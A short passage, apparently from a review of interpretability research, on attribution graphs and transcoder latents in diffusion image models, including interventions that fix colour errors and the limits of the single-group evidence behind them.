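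The graphs showed the model relying mainly on the prompt in early steps and on the emerging image in later ones, as researchers already knew. The graphs also helped to correct errors. Diffusion models tend to give objects their usual colours, so a request for a blue banana might produce a yellow one. Mazur and colleagues compared interventions on such errors with the same budget. Changing latents chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing only the latent for the desired result, and destroyed the object less often than changing latents that merely tended to be active at the same time. The colour results held in a second FLUX model and were in the same direction in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

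These comparisons are good evidence that the graphs identify latents that matter. But they come from one group, so there is much less evidence for circuits of latents here than for text, where several groups have tested circuits with different methods. Transcoders that skip steps would be a particular concern in diffusion models, where an error in one denoising step can carry over into all later ones.
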